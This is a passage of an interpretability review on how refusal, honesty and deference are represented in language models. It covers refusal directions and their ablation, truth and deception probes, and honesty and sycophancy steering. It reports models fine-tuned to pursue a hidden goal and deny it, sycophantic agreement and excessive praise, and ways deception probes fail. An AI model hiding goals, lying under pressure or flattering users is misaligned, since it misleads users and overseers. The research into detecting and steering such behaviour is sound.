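| Model lacks the ability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Most of these figures are roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. The team chose requests that Gemma refused before the intervention and reused them for the other models, so only Gemma's figures measure a fall from complete refusal. The low figures for Llama and Qwen may partly reflect requests that those models would have answered without the intervention.

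The outcome of a removal test also depends heavily on which prompts the direction came from. In a second test, on prompts pooled from all the categories, removing any one category's direction changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. None of the 11 directions was therefore necessary for refusal in general, although each was sufficient to make Gemma refuse. In Qwen, removing a single category's direction changed from about 1% to 74% of refusals. A direction built from all the categories had a broad effect in all three models, which suggests that the categories share a component.

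### Whether a model refuses and how

The 11 directions differ mainly in the kind of refusal they produce. When Joad and colleagues steered the model with the direction for users who treat it as a person, its response to a question about stealing was that it was an AI with no feelings or thoughts. The direction for inappropriate topics produced moral condemnation instead, and the direction for incomplete requests produced a claim that the model couldn't understand the question.

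For each direction, a judge model sorted steered refusals from 25 prompts by the reason given. In Gemma, every refusal under the two directions for missing abilities cited the model's limitations, while each safety direction mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for refusal under the direction for treating the model as a person, at 48%.

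These directions might reflect only the topics of the prompts used to build them. To check, the team rewrote the prompts to keep each subject but invite a different reason for refusing, then built new directions for Gemma from the rewritten prompts. With the direction built from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. For example, the unsteered model declined to describe human taxidermy because it is illegal, while the steered model said that an AI can't perform actions in the real world. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the reason as intended, but the other two had no measurable effect, so the directions only partly track the reason for a refusal.

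Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each category, the team ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, the same kind of comparison that identified slang features in Gemma. Some features ranked highly across all 11 categories. Many others mattered for only one or a few, such as those for terse "I don't understand" replies or repeated legal disclaimers. A direction for one category combines the shared features, which affect whether the model refuses, with some of the others, which affect how it refuses.

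Even core features can respond to different things in different datasets. One responded to requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but in the data on missing abilities it responded to requests for unsupported media.

The size of the core is uncertain because the team compared the top 1,000 features from each category. An SAE activates few features on any one token, so these lists probably include many that barely distinguish refusal from compliance. A stronger result is that averaging just ten top features for a category gave a vector that raised both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma and Llama. Vectors made from random features had much weaker effects.

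This arrangement resembles the one for informality, where a few features work across three languages and many more work in only one. However, the narrower refusal features aren't purely stylistic. "I can't do that" and "I won't do that because it is wrong" give different reasons, so they differ in content as well as wording.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

The categories in the previous study differed in many ways besides the reason for refusing. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used closely matched questions to study why a model withholds an answer. One pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. Another asked who wrote either *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. A third asked for a tutorial on either a harmful activity or a harmless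 one.

These pairs gave separate directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3-4B. Adding a direction made the model withhold answers more often and subtracting it made the model do so less often, while random vectors had no effect. The exception was adding the harm direction, which couldn't raise the refusal rate because the model already refused every harmful request. The most effective directions were only weakly similar, with cosines of 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm.

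Steering still affected more than the intended kind of abstention. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to withhold answers about invented things, but hardly affected its refusals of harmful requests. Changing either the harm direction or the missing-knowledge direction affected both other kinds of abstention. In one case, the model initially said it didn't recognise a film character, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

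### Refusing on instruction

A model can refuse because of its safety training or because someone told it to. When Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction controlled the refusals that came from safety training, but even five directions didn't reliably control refusals that followed an instruction.

In Llama, adding more than three directions gave little further control with one of the extraction methods, and removing directions didn't suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removing directions did change refusal, but it also made the text incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusal in either model.

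Wang and colleagues infer that refusal on instruction has a richer geometry, but they built the two sets of directions from different kinds of data. For safety, they contrasted harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from before any reply. For refusal in general, they followed one harmless question with either a refusing or an agreeing reply and read the activations at the end of that reply.

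The second contrast may capture the state of a model that has just refused, which may differ from what makes it refuse. If so, removing five such directions could fail even if instructed refusal depends on a single direction that this contrast doesn't reveal. The failure is therefore evidence that these five directions don't control instructed refusal, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour needs more than five.

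The abstention study supports this concern. When Itai and colleagues built directions from unmatched datasets instead of matched pairs, steering had consistently weaker effects on the same test questions. Those questions were constructed in the same way as the matched pairs, which probably favoured the directions built from those pairs, but the choice of data clearly matters. However, poor matching can't explain the gap between safety refusals and instructed ones, because the contrast for instructed refusal was the better matched of the two. The gap more likely arose because one contrast compared prompts while the other compared finished replies.

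A fairer test would compare activations at the end of the prompt for the same harmless questions with and without an instruction to refuse. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. Their finding that directions for safety refusals don't control refusal on instruction is more secure. It agrees with the results of Joad and colleagues, who removed a safety direction and found that refusals persisted in the non-safety categories.

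### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Even when a request is harmful, a model's judgment of harm can be separated from its refusal. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Llama and Qwen models, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about whether a request could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction mostly didn't.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated a version of this test on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen's judgments. It first appeared to flip 23% of Llama's, but it flipped none in a stricter comparison with random vectors of the same size. The causal evidence that this direction carries a judgment of harm is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

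A model may recognise much more about a request than it uses to decide whether to refuse. To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgments, copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, and measured how far the model's readings for refusal and moral judgment shifted. A score of 1 would mean that copying that part had the same effect as copying all the activations.

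One of the copied parts was a set of directions for moral content, found by contrasting moral and neutral texts. The other was a single direction for harm, which lies mostly outside the space spanned by the moral directions.

| Model | Effect of moral content on judgment | Effect of moral content on refusal | Effect of harm direction on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
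| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, refusal seems to depend on harm rather than on moral content in general. Copying 1, 3, 8 and 16 moral directions had effects of 0.05, 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66 on judgment. The effect on refusal rose from 0.03 with one direction to 0.27 with three, then was 0.22 to 0.24 with 8 and 16. So OLMo represents moral information that affects its judgments but has little effect on whether it refuses.

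The evidence for this contrast is limited. It comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a direct comparison of how moral content affects judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo also rarely refuses such requests, declining only about 17% of the most severe ones, so the effect appears mostly in its activations rather than its replies.

In Llama, by contrast, broad moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgment, and considerably more than the harm direction did. Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left accuracy unchanged. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction barely affected moral judgment. Qwen's refusal, unlike OLMo's, depends on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs are too few to tell whether moral content affects refusal as much as it affects judgment,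 as it does in Llama.

For GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the evidence is only correlational. During its written reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. These four models differ in size, training and architecture, so we can't tell why their refusals depend on different information.

A refusal direction may control the output much as a direction for a style feature like formality does. But the decision to refuse depends on a judgment of harm in some models and on a wider moral assessment in others, and finding the direction that produces refusals doesn't show which of the two a model uses.

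### Refusal in models that write out their reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect whether they refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning, so controlling it with a single direction is less simple than in ordinary chat models. Written reasoning also affects refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an analysis that described benign requests as harmful, the model refused all seven that it had previously answered. Inserting analyses with the opposite conclusion reversed some refusals.

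Reasoning doesn't always make this much difference. Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with and without its written reasoning stage, and the effects on abstention were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.94 for questions the model should decline and 0.93 for those it should answer.

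## How honesty is represented

A reader can usually tell from the text alone whether it is formal, but honesty is harder to judge because a false sentence may be a mistake, a lie, a joke or a line in a play. Researchers looking for an honesty direction therefore have to decide what counts as dishonest, and they have decided differently. Probes can detect from a model's activations whether a simple statement is true, and the best ones can often detect when a model contradicts what it represents as true. There is no good evidence yet that a probe can detect an intention to mislead.

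### Truth, assertion and intent

When the assistant calls herbal tea an established treatment for bacterial infection, its activations may or may not represent that claim as false. If they do, the assistant has asserted something it represents as false, but this doesn't establish that it did so to mislead the user.

A statement's truth, the speaker's belief in it and the speaker's honesty often don't match. A model that learned a false claim in training and repeats it is wrong but honest. A model that plays a conspiracy theorist at the user's request may say things it represents as false without misleading anyone. A company spokesperson can mislead customers using only true statements.

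### Truth and wording

Researchers usually train truth probes on short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", labelled true or false. Such a probe might only have learned which words tend to appear in true sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with classifiers that use the wording but not the activations. One classifier, trained on statements about cities and negated versions of those statements, was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than chance. Probes that Marks and Tegmark published for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B were right 96% and 99% of the time on the same test.

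A model's representation of truth also seems to change little when the style of the text changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, in medical question answering, changing the register of the text left the truth direction largely intact. Negating the statements or switching to a different collection of questions did make the probes fail. This is the most direct comparison of truth with style, and it suggests that a model can encode the two separately.

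*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) helps explain why negation causes problems for probes. The researchers trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scored every false statement above every true one. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC of almost 1 on similar statements but close to 0 on negated ones.

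The early probes partly detected whether a sentence contained "not". At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. An influential earlier finding that truth occupies two dimensions came from layer 12, so it may describe one stage of the computation rather than how the whole model represents truth.

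The number of dimensions may also depend on what a model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single truth axis with a probe that can use all the activations in small language models. The larger the share of facts a model couldn't produce, the further the single axis fell behind the probe.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lying

The broadest test of a general truth direction comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and built true and false statements of five types:

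- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

The researchers added two unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert, that counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies because they broke the expectation set by the prompt.

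Probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, and one trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

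It is less clear what this general direction represents. It may track something like whether the model is saying what the situation calls for, or it may add up several separate signals. It can't represent literal truth alone, because true statements count as honest in the five ordinary sets and as lies in the inverted one.

### Why ordinary cosines mislead

Most of the probes had ordinary cosine similarities near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues explain this with a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine:

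cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, but the activations in this study had fewer than about 100 effective dimensions. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, while the Mahalanobis cosine gives little weight to dimensions where the activations barely vary.

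Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The probes produce almost the same outputs because they differ only in their weight on the second dimension, which hardly varies.

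Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly built in, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that scores examples much as a near-perfect probe does will also do well. The measure therefore describes transfer more than it explains it. But it shows that perpendicular probes can detect the same thing, which is another reason not to infer much from a low cosine between two traits.

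### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that work across all domains and directions that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. Other directions worked for only some groups of domains.

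The specific directions were better for steering. The team added each direction to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the log-probability gap between the correct answer to a factual question and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised the gap by 0.05 on average, which improves the correct answer's odds by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the interventions mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answer. All the questions were factual, which favoured directions from factual datasets. The direction from sycophantic lying performed worse than the general one.

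Post-training seems to widen an existing gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Before post-training, probes trained on the non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both Llama's 70B and 8B models, which is already weak. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. In two Qwen2.5 models, this change appeared only when the team constrained the probes more tightly.

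### How far this settles the disagreement

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for different trivia datasets transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't. Most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5, which the team loosely calls near-orthogonal.

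The two studies measured different things. Ying and colleagues mostly gave the model statements that were true or false, while Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers as right or wrong. The second scheme counts an honest mistake as untruthful, so those probes may detect how likely the model is to have solved the problem. The signs of an unreliable answer could plausibly differ between arithmetic and biology.

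Azizian et al. and Ying et al. differ less in their results on joint training than in their conclusions. Azizian et al. found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than probes made for each one, while probes trained without the target dataset did substantially worse. But adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training. A direction that works on every dataset can therefore be a sum of specific ones, and Ying et al. suggest this as a reason their general direction fails to steer. The near-perfect transfer from definitional to empirical truth is better evidence of a shared representation, because it involved no joint training.

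The spectrum view doesn't account for the effects of layer and difficulty. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 because probes transferred best there, so their results show truth where its representation is most general. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes fail when checking a statement takes several steps. A probe trained on whether two cities are both in a given country scored 0.57 when the statement required counting over five cities, although a probe trained on the harder task reached 0.82. In some layers, putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced truth directions almost perpendicular to the original ones. The spectrum view explains why probes can transfer between some subjects and not others, but it doesn't show that one truth direction holds for every layer, task and prompt.

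### What deception probes respond to

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model is misleading someone, not just when a statement is false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied a common probe design in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They gave Gemma 2 9B the same true statement after a prompt to act as an honest person and after a prompt to act as a deceptive one, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't use the end of the statement.

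They trained 2,000 such probes, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception in new settings, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than what the model says.

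The result doesn't establish this. The prompts define the two classes the probe learns to separate, so changing the prompts changes what the probe detects, while changing the facts leaves the contrast the same. The researchers also supplied the statements in the training examples, so the model never produced a lie of its own. A probe that detected an instruction to play a deceptive character would show the same pattern.

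The baseline probe's mistakes fit this other explanation. It flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, along with a truthful answer about known software problems that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. It scored only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model holds to be true and then pressures it to say otherwise. A probe built from prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same part. Choosing the best type of probe for each of ten datasets after the fact raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797.

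In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on responses that contained falsehoods but no deception. Some were sarcastic or followed a request for only wrong answers. In others, the model spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant, rehearsed an actor's line, or translated a deceptive sentence. The probes often flagged these responses as deceptive, so the probes respond partly to features that tend to accompany deception, including the model's manner of speaking.

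### Role-play and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separate several of these features experimentally. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the answer suited the character.

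Most earlier probes seemed to work, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team then placed both true and false answers after the character prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

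The table shows five of the probes on Llama, described by the data used to train them.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
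| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the formatting test, and the exception did badly elsewhere. The probes had largely learned to detect disobedience, which makes sense for a model trained to be honest, since a lie usually breaks a standing instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a probe trained only where the model complies can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, even if truth is still readable from the activations.

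Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table to avoid this problem, so its perfect score on the formatting test is expected. Its score of 0.976 on the character test is more informative. When Llama argues that the Earth is flat, its activations still distinguish the answer that the ordinary assistant would give. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models, but other confounds may remain. One earlier probe passed all the confound tests on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

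The two definitions of lying also conflict. When a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, while von Klinski and colleagues would count a false one. No probe can match both definitions on such prompts. Formality has borderline cases too, but researchers agree on how to label the clear ones.

### Intent or a manner of speaking?

Later probes work much better, partly because they have a narrower target. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that the model believes are false, regardless of its intent. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if training instilled it. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations, nearly all of which contain enough information to identify the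 falsehood.

They then tested cases where the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. They used versions of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. A probe told their denials apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. The wording can't explain this result, but differences between the two fine-tuned models might. Another test avoided this problem by comparing each model's denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it lacked. Scores ranged from 90.4% to 99.7% for five of the eight models, but were 81%, 83% and 63% for the other three.

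The probes also detected falsehoods about politically sensitive topics in models developed in China. All four types of probe scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest. One of the four was a set of simple linear probes, so detecting these falsehoods didn't require a complicated classifier.

However, the probes read activations after a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" In the hidden-goal tests, the model's probability of admitting the lie was about as informative as the main probe, with median scores of 91.3% and 90.8%. The probes may therefore detect that the model is already close to admitting the lie.

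The results also depend on which character the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but behave normally with free users. The model denied this goal to both groups. The probe scored 99.7% on denials to business customers and 75% on denials to free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught only 2% of the denials to free users. The team suggests that the character shown to free users may "believe" it has no such goal. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary assistant's view remained readable when a prompt set the character. Training a character into a model may change more of what the model represents than prompting does, but one model is too little evidence to be sure.

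These studies count against the idea that honesty is only a matter of wording. Identical denials can have different activations, and truth probes still work when the register changes. But many deception probes detect a role, an instruction or a departure from one, and none of the results isolates intent. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about intent needs evidence from interventions as well as correlations. For example, a researcher could keep the instructions the same, vary what the model stands to gain from misleading the user, and test whether altering the supposed intent direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

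### Steering towards honesty

Steering can make a model more honest, at least when it is under pressure to lie. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) derived an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios. In each, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The prompts differed only in a final instruction to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The direction came from a linear classifier trained on the resulting activations, and was close to the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions.

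Instead of adding the same vector to every token, their most effective method changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary:

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v if h·v < m, and otherwise h′ = h

Here v is the unit-length honesty direction, m is the boundary, and s is a target value typical of honest replies or somewhat higher. Every token with an honesty value below m moves to s, and the rest stay unchanged.

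The team applied steering to a copy of Llama that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%. A second method, which reflects dishonest tokens across the boundary, raised it to 74.6%.

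The steered model was more honest than the original, so steering did more than repair the damage from fine-tuning. The first method also raised honesty in the original Llama, from 53.6% to 81.2%. Herbster and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves the honesty direction in place, because a vector from the original model still works in the fine-tuned one. But very different vectors can have the same effect, as they did for authors' styles, so this result doesn't establish that the model's own representation is unchanged.

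The vector may also work by making the model less obedient to instructions to deceive. It comes from a contrast between two instructions, and MASK's prompts push the model to lie, often as part of a role. A model that followed such prompts less closely would score as more honest even if it represented truth in the same way. This could also explain results from *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%, but lying is part of the impostors' role.

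This may also explain why honesty steering worked much better for Herbster and colleagues than for Ying and colleagues. Ying and colleagues tested whether a truth direction helps a model favour the correct answer to a factual question, which depends on its knowledge. Herbster and colleagues tested whether a model's statements would match what it already represented as true. As with formality, a single vector can greatly change a model's output, but there is little evidence that it changes what the model represents as true.

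## How deference is represented

A model can reject a claim warmly or accept it curtly, but it usually defers politely, so deference can look like a feature of tone. Researchers call excessive deference sycophancy, and several studies have tried to separate what a model concedes from how it words the concession. Praise behaves much like a style, but agreeing with a false claim is harder to describe that way because it seems to involve what the model represents as true and how credible the claim appears.

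### Politeness and giving way

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that common measures of sycophancy confuse it with politeness. In their example, a user says they like a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. If the model replies that it understands the appeal but sees serious flaws, it is being polite and independent, whereas if it just says "I like the poem", it is being curt and sycophantic.

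In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the original comments said the poster was in the wrong. The model rewrote them to engage more with the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on a scale that counts validation, positivity, indirectness and acceptance of the poster's framing. A sycophancy direction built from labels like these could therefore be largely a politeness direction.

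### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They kept only arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model reliably got right when the user expressed no view. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement as repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, whatever the answer.

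For example, a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement, and answering 6 is correct disagreement. If the user had instead claimed that the answer was 6, answering 6 would be genuine agreement. Praise can accompany any of these answers, so "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. To make the praise clearly excessive, the team had users introduce themselves as professors.

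For each behaviour, the team computed a direction by taking the mean activation at the end of the reply across examples that showed the behaviour, then subtracting the mean across all other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

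Steering was also selective. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, in the steered behaviour and in whichever of the other two changed more.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B, intended change | Qwen3-30B, largest side effect | Llama-3.1-8B, intended change | Llama-3.1-8B, largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
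| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In Llama, steering praise had a side effect about as large as the intended effect of steering either kind of agreement, so the behaviors are less clearly separated in that model. The team also measured praise only by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, which may miss flattery in ordinary replies.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have distinct representations. For praise, this is well supported. For the two kinds of agreement, a simpler account would produce the same results. Suppose the model has one direction, a, for whether a reply matches the user's claim, and a perpendicular direction, t, for whether the reply is true. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means gives a − t for sycophantic agreement and a + t for genuine agreement, apart from a constant. The cosine between them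 is

cos = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

In early layers, the model has not yet computed whether the reply is true, so t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. As t grows to match a, the cosine falls towards 0. A cosine of 0.07 would mean that t is about 93% as long as a.

The same account explains the selective steering. When the user is wrong, adding a and subtracting t both push the model towards the user's answer, because that answer agrees with the user and is false. When the user is right, the two push in opposite directions and largely cancel. Sycophantic agreement might then be a combination of agreement and falsehood, with no representation of its own. This fits less well with a result from Ying and colleagues, whose probes for ordinary truth barely detected sycophantic lying. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

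The effects were also much weaker on harder questions that the team had not filtered by whether the model knew the answer. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Strong steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this only to 45.3%.

Praise seems closer to a style, since it can accompany any answer and its direction is distinct from early on. But praise also depends on context. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) scored praise against the quality of what the user had written and the user's likely ability, since praise that suits a five-year-old may be excessive for an engineer. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

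### A direction for agreement in general

Most work on steering sycophancy subtracts activations for agreement from activations for disagreement, then checks whether steering with the difference makes the model agree less with users. It doesn't separate true claims from false ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested what such a direction affects by giving Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

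Testing both sides also gives a better measure of sycophancy. Llama agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed when the user said the reverse, so its answers showed a preference for books, not sycophancy. On seven topics, including tea versus coffee and cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took, on average 93% of the time.

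Steering towards disagreement cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%. It also made Llama less likely to agree with correct statements, including that the Earth is round and that the moon landing was real. Among correct statements that Llama had accepted about as often as the sycophantic ones, agreement fell by 14%. The supposed sycophancy direction therefore captures agreement in general, although steering along it reduces agreement with facts much less. One likely reason is that Llama has stored knowledge about the shape of the Earth but nothing comparable about whether tea is better than coffee.

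Two differences in method explain why Buchan found one direction where Vennemeyer and colleagues found two. Buchan subtracted all agreement from all disagreement, which removes any information about whether the agreement was warranted. Buchan also steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that warranted and unwarranted agreement share a direction in early layers.

Buchan found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along different dimensions at layer 8, and the difference was larger than between random splits of the same data. But the two groups also cover different subjects, which could produce this result even if the model represented agreement the same way in both.

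### Does a casual register cause sycophancy?

The 93% figure came from a casual prompt that told the model it was a friend having a conversation. Agreement on the same topics fell to 5% when Buchan used a neutral prompt, and to 2% when the prompt cast the model as an expert. If register alone causes the difference, the style of a user's message can trigger an alignment-relevant trait.

However, the three prompts differ in more than register. The casual prompt also includes the instruction to "share your genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis" and introduces the claim with "I think". The neutral prompt attributes the claim to no one, and the expert prompt attributes it to "a user". This difference alone could matter, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophancy differed between "I believe" and "they believe".

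The topics also matter, because whether cats or dogs are better has no correct answer. Under the other two prompts, Llama mostly endorsed neither side. In the casual prompt, the user asked it to pick one, and it had only the user's opinion to guide the choice. A fairer test would keep "I think" and the request for an opinion in every prompt, and change only how formally the rest is worded.

Even a clean result would not show that casualness and deference share a representation. A model could detect that a conversation is friendly and become more likely to agree as a result, much as detecting harm makes it more likely to refuse. Casualness would then help trigger deference but be represented separately from it.

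The effect of steering also depended on the framing. At half the earlier strength, the same vector reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3 percentage points under the casual one. Side effects measured in one register may therefore not hold in another.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

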